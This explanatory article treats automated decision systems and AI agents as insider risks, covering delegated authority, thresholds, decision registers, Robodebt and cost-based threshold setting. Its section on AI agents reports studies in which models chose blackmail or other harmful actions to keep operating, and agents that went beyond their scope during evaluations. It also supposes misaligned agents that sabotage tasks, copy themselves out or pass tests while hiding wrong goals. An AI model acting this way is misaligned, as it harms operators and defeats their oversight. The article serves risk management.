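# Insider-style risk from automated decision systems: delegated authority, thresholds, permissions and scarce human review

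## What makes an automated system an insider risk

An automated decision system is software whose output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Some of these systems follow fixed rules, and some compute a score from a statistical model. Others are AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions through other software. Companies and public bodies use automated decision systems to pay claims, sort applications and manage accounts, usually because cases arrive faster than staff could read them. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access does harm with it, on purpose or not. The term originally covered employees and contractors, but many security specialists now apply it to software too, because a program authorised to spend money or close a case already has the access that an outside attacker would have to steal.

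A retailer gets a message about a parcel that never came. Its refund software finds the order, checks that the claim is for less than $50 and sends $38 back to the customer's card. At a benefits office, a program closes a claimant's case because thirty days have passed without an answer to a letter about income. In a company's IT department, an AI agent reads an alert about a login from an unfamiliar country, looks up the employee's recent activity and locks the account at two in the morning. People had decided earlier, in general terms, what the software should do in such cases, but nobody decided these individual ones.

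Those people handed over delegated authority, the power an organisation gives a system to act in its name within stated limits. The refund software's limit is $50 a claim. That figure is also a threshold, the configured value of a score, amount or count at which the system's action changes. The benefits office has a threshold of thirty days, and the IT department may have told its agent to lock any account whose risk score passes 0.9. A permission is a technical right to read, change or start something in another system, and it can allow far more than the organisation intended to delegate. A retailer may intend its software to pay out up to $50 a claim while the payment account behind it would release $50,000. The software reaches that account through an integration, a standing connection that lets one system use another, usually with a stored token or key that nobody has to type in again.

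Such a system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful or improper case that the system lets through, such as a refund for a parcel that did arrive. A false alarm is a proper case that the system stops, refuses or flags, such as a benefits claim closed because the claimant's reply was still unopened in the post room when the thirty days ran out. The retailer will at least find its misses somewhere in its own accounts. The benefits office's false alarm harms the claimant, and the rent the claimant could not pay doesn't appear in the office's accounts. The office may even record the closure as a saving.

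### What the official definitions cover

US federal agencies take their definition of insider threat from the policy of the National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body that a presidential order created in 2011. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a government resource, including networks and systems. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harms include espionage, terrorism, and the loss or degradation of a department's resources.

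*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes insider threat in any kind of organisation as the potential for an insider to use authorised access, or an understanding of the organisation, to harm it. This definition also covers harm done without malice. CISA separates negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, such as someone who mistypes an email address and sends a document to a competitor. A report by the research firm Ponemon, summarised in TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, attributed 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malicious intent.

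The refund software fits CISA's wording except for the word "person". It has authorised access to the retailer's money, and with a badly chosen limit it would drain that money without intending to. CISA's examples of insiders are all human and include employees, vendors, custodians and repair staff. The closest CISA comes to software is a category of indirect third-party threats, which it describes as flaws in systems that expose resources to a threat actor. Even in that category, it is someone else who exploits the flaw.

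CISA could have widened the definition on September 9, 2026, when it published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. The revision added material on artificial intelligence, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, this material covers AI as a means to manipulate or deceive and does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide leaves out the risk that AI agents and machine accounts themselves create. The machine identities in the article's headline come from security practitioners the outlet interviewed. The guide therefore covers an employee fooled by a cloned voice, but not an AI agent that locks the wrong account.

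The guide's description of a good programme is also built around people. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* says that an effective programme identifies the organisation's most valuable assets, and controls and tracks access to them. Both steps apply equally to software. The programme also assesses the risk that individual insiders pose and works directly with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour to deter them, but this advice has no obvious meaning for a refund rule.

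Some security chiefs already count AI agents as insiders, ahead of the guide. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security firm SailPoint, includes "machine accounts or AI agents" among insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, another security vendor, in which 95% said insider risk from AI agents had shown up at their companies. Firms that sell monitoring for AI agents benefit from finding that agents need it, and "shown up" is a loose measure of harm. The survey is therefore better evidence of how security chiefs now classify agents than of how much damage the agents do.

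### How far the comparison with people holds

Access is the feature of human insider risk that transfers best to automated systems. Ordinary defences keep out those without permission to enter, and an insider already has permission. When the refund software presents its stored key, the payment provider checks that the key is valid, but not whether the refund should be made, and sends the money. Other systems trust the software as they would trust a clerk with the right login, and each relies on the confirmation before it. The accounting system books the payment because the payment provider confirmed it, and the customer database marks the complaint as settled because the accounting system booked the payment.

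The resulting records are accurate. A log entry will correctly show that the refund software paid $38 on a certain order at a certain time, under a valid key and within its limit, whether or not the parcel arrived. Booth says that harmful acts by people blend into "everyday, authorized workflows". Mika Aalto of the training company Hoxhunt, also in Alger's article, compares insider threats to needles in boxes of needles. Both descriptions fit software at least as well, and valid logs are a large part of why such harm is discovered late. Much the same is true of an agent that an outsider has taken over. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Ryan McCurdy of the database company Liquibase says that a compromised agent may still be doing exactly what it has permission to do. Security engineers call one version of this the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone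 without the necessary permissions tricks into using its own.

*Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, gives three reasons why human insiders escape notice. They already have access, so access controls do not stop them. They can do damage in small increments over a long period. Other employees fail to report what they see, because they lack training or are reluctant to turn in a co-worker. The first two reasons also apply to an automated refund rule that overpays by a few dollars at a time. The third does not, and the position is arguably worse for software, because no co-worker is there to see what it does.

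Automated systems have no motives, unlike the intentional insiders CISA describes, who act for personal gain or to "get even", often over a missed promotion or a dismissal. When a refund rule causes a loss, an investigator who looks for a grievance will find one, if at all, in a person involved, such as the employee who changed the setting or the customer who worked out that claims of $49 always go through.

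Deterrence, like motive, does not apply to automated systems. The federal minimum standards require cleared employees to sign an acknowledgement that the agency monitors their activity and can use it against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Banners on the network repeat the warning. When these measures work, it is because people fear prosecution and dismissal. In Global Security Mag's article, Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore calls AI agents "interns with root access and no fear of HR" (root access is unrestricted control of a computer). A fixed rule cannot respond to a warning banner, and although a language model can read one, it has no career to lose.

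Insider-threat programmes also look for warning signs, on the idea that a person in trouble shows it before doing harm. Federal insider-threat staff may draw on disciplinary files, payroll records, foreign travel reports, financial disclosures and polygraph results, and the standards require agencies to teach employees what suspicious behaviour looks like. Software doesn't show these personal signs, but its configuration history shows when someone changed a limit. An organisation can also test a rule on thousands of old cases before applying it to a live one, which no employer could do with a clerk. An insider programme that simply adds service accounts to its list of employees will look for the human signs and neglect the configuration history and testing.

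Software also adds speed and repetition, which people lack or have only in small amounts. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Paul Reid of the security-testing firm AttackIQ contrasts the pace of human users with the "overwhelming speed and force" of agents. Repetition matters more than it sounds, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 claims a day, of which 1,500 are for amounts between $50 and $500, and 4% of those 1,500 are improper. The retailer intends to pay claims below $50 automatically and send larger ones to staff, but someone enters the limit as $500. The software now pays 60 improper claims a day that staff would have had a chance to catch. At an average of $180 each, that comes to $10,800 a day, or $324,000 over thirty days.

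Suppose a hundred clerks did the same work instead, and one of them misremembered the limit in the same way. She would handle a hundred claims a day, of which fifteen would fall in the affected band and, on average, 0.6 of those would be improper. Her mistake would cost about $108 a day, a hundredth of the software's loss, because she would handle a hundredth of the claims. The other ninety-nine clerks would still apply the right limit, so her figures would differ from theirs and a supervisor might ask why. When software applies one wrong limit to every case, there are no figures based on the right limit to compare with its own. Its decisions are also consistent, which many managers would take as a sign of quality.

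### The dispute over AI agents

A stronger claim is that an AI agent can resemble a deliberate insider, not just a careless one. The fullest statement of this claim is *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI models. It describes the potential insider risk from AI models in high-stakes settings, mainly government agencies and their contractors, as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose.

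The official definitions of an insider threat can be reduced to two elements. An insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, with or without intent. Deployments inside the US military illustrate the first element. AI models now run on its classified networks, and one platform, GenAI.mil, has reached over 1.3 million users. For the second element, behaviours that researchers have seen in experiments can be matched with categories from the insider-threat manuals. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders would be committing unauthorised disclosure, and one that tampers with its assigned task would be committing sabotage. A model that copies itself out of the organisation's systems might be committing theft. Ordinary mistakes can also expose information.

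Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing programmes may not cover AI models at all, because most of the frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel". They suggest that models may therefore pose a higher risk than people do, since programmes for monitoring people already exist.

CISA's September guide confirmed the gap in coverage three months later. The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" fits the effects of human and AI insider risks, since a file leaked by a model is as exposed as one leaked by a person, but the two risks call for different controls, as the memorandum's own recommendations show. The human measures that Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt include engaging with individuals on the path to a damaging act. Their minimum list for AI models omits engagement, presumably because nobody knows what it would mean for a model. The list consists of adversarial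 testing in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block actions, and control measures that hold even if the other two fail.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents inside an organisation as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, since they receive broad access as insiders do and can act at a scale more typical of outsiders. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further than the Apollo memorandum and calls the human analogy "precise" in one case, that of an agent that picked up a subtly wrong goal in training, passes every test, and diverges only in use. The survey adds that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because an agent that failed its tests would not count as an example. The claim therefore does not show how many such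 agents exist, or whether better tests would leave fewer of them.

Others think treating AI agents as a new category of insider risk is a distraction. In the opinion piece *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Aviv Nahum, who heads the insider-risk vendor Above Security, takes a similar position in SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). He writes that AI "isn't a new insider risk category" and that it exposes how many existing programmes never had a way to tell why someone was performing a task. He thinks a company needs one programme that assesses what each identity does, whether person or agent, and whether that activity is a concern. Nahum sells that kind of programme, but the argument still has force, because much of the damage an agent could do on its first day comes from access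 its account already had, and accounts with too much access were a problem well before language models.

This disagreement depends largely on whether an agent will take harmful actions that nobody asked for. If it will not, well-managed access and protection against hijacking deal with most of the danger, and Cosgrove and Nahum are close to right. If it will, well-managed access limits the damage but does not address the cause, and an organisation also has to find out how the agent behaves under pressure.

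The best-known evidence on that question is "Agentic Misalignment", a study that the AI laboratory Anthropic published in 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that the researchers stress-tested leading AI models in simulated corporate environments. Under enough pressure, the models chose harmful actions to reach their goals or to keep themselves in operation. Pistillo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models may blackmail the people who develop or deploy them. Because the researchers simulated the companies and applied the pressure deliberately, the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often an agent in an ordinary IT department would. Pistillo and colleagues concede that the whole body of evidence has a similar limit, since misbehaviour in controlled adversarial settings does not necessarily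 carry over into deployment.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their assigned scope during security evaluations and reached other organisations' systems. These incidents slightly narrow the gap between simulation and practice, and they make it hard to argue that agents cause harm only when someone hijacks them. They are still not enough to estimate how an agent that locks accounts will behave in routine operation.

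None of this evidence applies to the retailer's $500 limit. Anthropic's experiment required a model with a goal, information about what stood in the way of that goal, and a choice of actions. A rule that pays every claim below a fixed amount has none of these, so pressure such as the threat of replacement does not change its behaviour. The fix for an untrustworthy agent would not help either, because the refund software was already following its instructions perfectly. The access-first approach would also have missed the mistake, since software permitted only to pay refunds would still lose the retailer $10,800 a day.

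The harm an automated system can do depends on the authority delegated to it as well as on its autonomy. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-level scale, from software that returns a fixed output for a fixed input, rated "minimal risk", to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously, rated very high risk and hard to audit. The scale seems right as a ranking of how hard systems are to predict, but it leaves out delegated authority, which affects how much harm they can do. A program that closes benefit cases after thirty days sits near the bottom of the scale, yet it can end thousands of people's payments overnight. An agent near the top that may only draft emails for an employee to send can do much less harm. An organisation that went by autonomy alone would inspect the email agent first and might never inspect the benefits program.

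## Listing the decisions that no person makes

An organisation has to find its automated decisions before it can put limits on them. It can do this by looking at things that have already happened, such as money that left the company, and asking who or what decided on each of them. This works better than asking each department what software it runs.

The example from here on is an invented British retailer, larger than the one with the $50 limit. It receives 20,000 refund claims a day, averaging £40 each, or £800,000 in all. Improper claims make up 2% of the total, or 400 a day. If these also average £40, paying them all costs £16,000 a day. The retailer employs 12 people to check claims. Each can check 50 a day properly, so together they can check 600, or 3% of the total. Checking every claim would take 400 people. Software therefore settles nearly all the claims, and the managers want to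 know exactly which decisions they have left to it.

### Working back from the effects

The search covers payments made, cases closed and permissions changed. For payments, the retailer takes one day's refunds from its payment provider's statement, because the refund software's own log, though easier to get, omits payments made by other programs. The statement shows which account ordered each refund, and sorting its 20,000 lines by account takes minutes. Most of the refunds come from the refund software and some from the twelve checkers. Another 150 come from an account that nobody in the refund team recognises. It belongs to a script that a developer wrote two years ago to repay customers whenever a courier reports a parcel lost. The developer has left, but the courier's messages still trigger the script, which has no upper limit.

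The retailer next looks for the rule that should be behind each account. For fixed software, the rule is in the configuration. For an AI agent, it may be one sentence in the agent's written instructions, and that sentence may be as vague as "resolve complaints fairly", which is also worth knowing. The retailer then does the same for closed claims, using the change history in its customer database, and for permissions, using the directory that records which employees may use which systems.

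This method finds only decisions that have already had an effect. A rule that freezes all refunds after a fraud alert won't show up if there has been no alert, so the retailer also has to check each account's permissions for actions it could take but hasn't yet taken.

The trace can also stop at the account. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, in which 43% of organisations said their AI agents act through shared or generic service accounts. Another 31% said agents act under a human user's identity, and 36% said agents have dedicated identities (organisations could give more than one answer). If the refund software and the lost-parcel script shared an account, the payment provider's statement would show the same name for both. An agent that works under an employee's login is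 worse for tracing, because the record then names a person who may have had no part in the decision.

### Why a list of software products misses decisions

The list should have an entry for each decision rather than each product, because one product can make several decisions. A single customer-service package may pay claims, refuse them, close them and ban customers, and each of these decisions has different limits and harms different people. One decision can also involve several products, with a score from one, a threshold in another and the payment in a third. A product list can also miss software that was never bought. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes agents that arrive as plugins, workflows built without code, new features switched on in existing services, or quick internal scripts. The retailer's lost-parcel script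 fits the last description, although it isn't AI.

Several surveys suggest that such surprises are common. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had found "at least one AI agent or workflow" that was new to their security or IT staff, and 41% said this had happened several times. They most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms (47%). Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents they had. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

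The phrase "agent or workflow" covers much simpler things than AI agents, and "at least one" groups a company that found a single stray script with one that found a hundred. The sales team that built a workflow may have known all about it, even if security did not. A manager who found an unknown agent in March and dealt with it could honestly feel confident in January, so 82% and 68% need not be the contradiction the CSA takes them for. The count could also be too low, since a company that never looked for unknown agents would not have found any.

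Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) describes another CSA survey, sponsored by the security company Zenity, of 445 IT and security professionals. In it, 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to show whether the problem is minor or serious. Only 5% said their organisation centralises the adoption of agents. This figure seems more useful because it suggests that most companies have no single office that could produce the list on request.

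Ponemon carried out the largest of these surveys, and a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also draws on it. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year as AI Creates New* (2026) reports that nearly half of respondents said they had minimal or no visibility into what agents do. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 practitioners, but they came from only 354 organisations, all of which had suffered a material insider event, so the sample does not represent organisations in general. DTEX also sells insider-risk products. Only 19% of respondents classified AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. The security chiefs in the Trellis survey seemed far more alarmed, but they were a different group answering different questions.

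Phrasing can reverse the result even within one survey. Baron's headline figure, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do, includes everyone who chose any answer weaker than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them.

Respondents cannot count agents they have not found, so none of these figures can show how many unknown agents exist, what permissions they hold or how much harm they do. An auditor could make a better estimate by tracing a sample of payments and permission changes at each company and comparing the results with the company's own list.

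### When a person is involved but does not decide

Tracing is harder when a person approves the software's output before it takes effect, but such a decision can still belong on the list. The best-known legal authority for including it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

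Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article for the first time in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges found that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. They also found the effect significant, because a German court had established that banks almost always refuse consumers whose scores are too low. The court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

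The court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant a detailed explanation, because it would not have decided anything. The bank would owe her one but could not give it, because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption covers SCHUFA.

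The ruling concerns personal data, and the judges set no percentage for how closely a lender must follow a score for the ruling to apply. But it suggests a practical test for the retailer. If its software marks some claims as suspicious and the checkers refuse 98 of every 100 marked claims, the marking belongs on the list, with its own threshold. The checkers may be agreeing because the software is right, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether their review adds anything. Listing the marking still takes little effort, and leaving it out would hide the setting that decides most of those cases.

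In Australia, officials did make a real decision in each case, but the software then made a further decision that Parliament had assigned to a person. The Targeted Compliance Framework sets tasks, such as job searches and appointments, that unemployed people must complete to keep their income support. Those who repeatedly fail to complete them without a valid reason lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payment cancelled and must wait four weeks before it can resume. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, runs the payments.

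The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how Services Australia cancelled a person's payment. An official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. An official who was not satisfied recorded the failure, and the computer system immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022 this matched the law, which said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so someone also had to consider whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. The explanatory papers gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

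Nobody changed the software, and officials did not consider the new question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. An auditor who asked only whether a person was involved would have been told yes, and would have had to ask who decided to cancel the payments to discover that nobody had made that decision since April 2022.

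In April 2021 Services Australia asked the department what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. Days later the department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and the Ombudsman saw no sign that Services Australia pursued the question. Inside the department, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. Quality checks also missed the error. Staff tested the software against business rules, a test it could pass even if those rules were out of date, and the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone tested it against the law.

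Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. The system then automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the same Act, and the department did not pause those cancellations until September. A list that started from cancelled payments would have included both sections. In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the department accepted all the recommendations.

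### Who may grant the authority

Australian social security law treats a decision by the computer program as a decision of the department's Secretary, so the cancellations always had a legal owner. Day-to-day control is a separate matter from legal liability. It requires an owner who knows the rule exists, can change or stop it, and hears when the law or the business changes. The Secretary had the power to stop the cancellations and eventually did, but for more than a year nobody connected the amended law with the unchanged program.

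The title of Camille Stewart Gloster's 2026 article for the security magazine CSO states her position: *Delegation is a risk decision every leader makes, not an ops choice*. An operations choice here is the kind a team makes when it switches approvals from manual to automatic because its queue is too long. The refund figures are a good reason to agree with her.

Suppose each checker at the retailer may approve refunds of up to £200, and an operations manager sets the software to pay claims up to the same limit. This lets the software pay out far more in a day than any checker can. A checker handles 50 claims a day and so can pay out at most £10,000, while the software handles nearly all of the 20,000 daily claims, worth close to £800,000. Nobody in the refund team may spend that much on their own judgement, so nobody there can delegate that authority. Someone who could approve the daily total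 should approve the setting.

A finance director doesn't know that the courier's lost-parcel messages are unreliable, and will stop reading the settings if they have to sign off forty a month. The people who run the process should therefore propose the rule, and the senior person should accept or reject the loss that could follow from it. Small decisions can stay with the team, but whether a decision counts as small should depend on the most the system could lose, regardless of how simple or autonomous the system is.

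Current practice seems to leave much of this to technical staff. In Baron's survey, 28% of organisations named security as mainly responsible for how AI agents get access to systems, 21% named development or engineering, 19% named IT, and 9% reported no clear owner. The question was about access, so a business manager may own the decisions at some of these organisations. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists accountability that is hard to trace among the risks of AI agents, and tracing it will be even harder if the only person on record is the engineer who set up the login.

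### Filling in a decision register

The results of the search go into a decision register, a list with one entry for each kind of action that takes effect without a person deciding the case. Each entry gives the action and the rule and threshold that trigger it, with the values from the live configuration. It should also cite the law or policy that the rule carries out, so that anyone who changes "must" to "may" in that text can find the software that depends on it. The entry lists every permission the account has, including those the rule doesn't need, and names the owner. It also records the greatest possible loss per hour, whether anyone can undo the action, and who reviews it.

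To work out the greatest loss per hour, suppose the software can send one refund a second and the payment provider accepts refunds of up to £5,000 from the software's account. If fraudsters flood the software with false claims at its £200 limit, the retailer loses 3,600 × £200, or £720,000, in an hour. If someone mistypes or removes that limit, the loss rises to 3,600 × £5,000, or £18 million, unless the money runs out first. The register should list the £18 million, because nothing outside the software would prevent that loss. The expected loss in an ordinary hour, roughly £667 in improper claims out of about 833 claims received, is much too low for this purpose.

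The retailer's first three entries might look like this, assuming that at any time about 5,000 claims are waiting for the customer to send proof.

| | Pay a claim | Close a claim unpaid | Give an employee access to the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and threshold | The order exists and the claim is for £200 or less | The customer has not sent proof within 14 days | The staff database lists the employee in the refund team |
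| Permissions | Refunds of up to £5,000 each | Can close any customer's case | Can change any employee's access to any system |
| Owner | Finance director | Head of customer service | None found |
| Greatest loss per hour | £18 million | £200,000, which customers lose | No sum; depends on what the employee can then reach |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only if the customer pays the money back | Yes, if someone notices and reopens the claim | The access, yes; what the employee did with it, perhaps not |
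| Who reviews it? | 12 checkers, up to 600 claims a day | Nobody | Nobody |

The lost-parcel script needs its own entry, with the owner and limit blank for now. Reviewers check only the decisions that put the retailer's own money at risk. When the software wrongly closes a claim, the customer bears the loss and nobody at the retailer reviews the decision. The finance director, asked to name who is responsible for the authority to pay out £18 million an hour, will probably want to know why the account can send £5,000 when the software should never pay a claim above £200.

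## Choosing the rule and the threshold

It helps to check whether a rule measures the right thing before asking whether its threshold is right. The retailer's register gives £200 as the limit for an automatic refund, and a manager who reads it will probably ask whether that is too high. But the retailer wants to know whether a claim is honest, and its software checks only that the order exists and how much the claim is for. Most rules have a gap like this because software can act only on what it can measure. If the gap is wide enough, moving the threshold does not help, as the Australian government's Robodebt scheme showed at great expense.

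### How averaging creates a false debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) searched for people who had reported too little income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the report was correct, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

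In this example, a woman is out of work from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then starts a full-time job. The benefit rules are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earns | A$0 | A$2,000 |
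| Benefit she receives | A$600 | None |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on that average | A$175 | She claims none |
| Overpayment the system finds | A$425 | None |

The system calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of thirteen fortnights and bills her A$5,525. She owes nothing. Her reports and the tax record were both accurate.

The system would also bill A$5,525 to a man who earned the same A$26,000 that year at a steady A$1,000 a fortnight, and who collected benefits from July to December by reporting no earnings. He would owe all of it. No debt threshold can separate these two people, since the department would pursue both if the threshold were A$5,000 and neither if it were A$6,000. Payslips would tell them apart, but the scheme covered benefits back to 2010–11, so some people had to find five-year-old payslips.

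Uneven earnings are common among people who need benefits. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed data for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, and ANU Reporter quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that". The department could have found the fault at little cost by averaging the incomes of a few hundred people whose payslips it already held and counting the false debts. Any organisation can run the same kind of test on a proposed rule before debating thresholds.

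### What Robodebt cost and who knew

The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reported in July 2023 that averaging often gave wrong results and did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act requires. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in a statement issued the same day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

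Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services advised that this use of averaging was unlawful. The proposal to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but thought there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

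In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It kept using income averaging even though a tribunal had rejected the method in numerous individual appeals. Those decisions were the clearest available sign that the rule was wrong, and the Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention.

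In 2020 the government decided to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$112 million for the people affected. The judge saw a "massive failure of public administration" but little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. New evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the case, and the settlement of June 2026 adds A$475 million in compensation. It also covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless abuse of official power.

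According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered for a share, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it may be money that the government had no right to claim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had repaid an averaged debt. Those who want an individual assessment will wait longer, with the first of these payments expected in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

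### Turning two costs into a threshold

Once a rule measures something relevant, the organisation can work out when the software should act on it. Suppose the retailer replaces its bare £200 limit with a statistical model that estimates *p*, the probability that a claim is improper. If the retailer pays the claim, it loses the cost of a miss, C_miss, with probability *p*. If it stops the claim, it incurs the cost of a false alarm, C_alarm, with probability 1 − *p*. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping the claim is then cheaper on average when

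*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_alarm

which rearranges to

*p* > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

A miss costs the retailer the average refund, £40. Suppose a false alarm costs it £10 in phone calls and lost custom, because the customer complains and eventually gets the refund. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2. At that probability, paying and stopping each cost £8 on average. For a claim with a probability of 0.1, paying costs £4 and stopping costs £9, so the software should pay.

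*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Much software simply uses a cut-off of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this is "most likely not optimal". At 0.5 the retailer would pay a claim with a 40% chance of being improper, accepting an average loss of £16 to avoid one of £6. In the manual's example, lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one, so the formula puts the threshold at one sixth.

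Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged, according to teaching slides from LMU Munich. A retailer that can't put an exact price on a false alarm can still use the formula if it is willing to say that a miss is about four times as bad.

Deciding whose costs to count is harder. The £10 figure is based on the assumption that honest customers complain until they are paid, but some will give up, and each of those loses £40. Adding that loss to the retailer's £10 brings the cost of a false alarm to £50 and raises the threshold to 0.56. If the retailer looked only at its own accounts, it would count the £40 it wrongly refused to pay as a gain. A false alarm would then appear to earn it £30, and the cheapest policy would be to refuse every claim. Elkan warns against "economically incoherent" costs, such as these,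 in which a mistake makes a profit.

Robodebt had the same flaw. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the inquiry's preface on officials who wanted to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A false debt that someone paid would have counted towards those savings as much as a real one.

### Checking that the score is a probability

The formula needs a calibrated probability, which means that about 20% of the claims scored 0.2 are improper, about 50% of those scored 0.5, and so on. The retailer can test this by investigating old claims with scores near 0.2, for example, and counting how many were improper.

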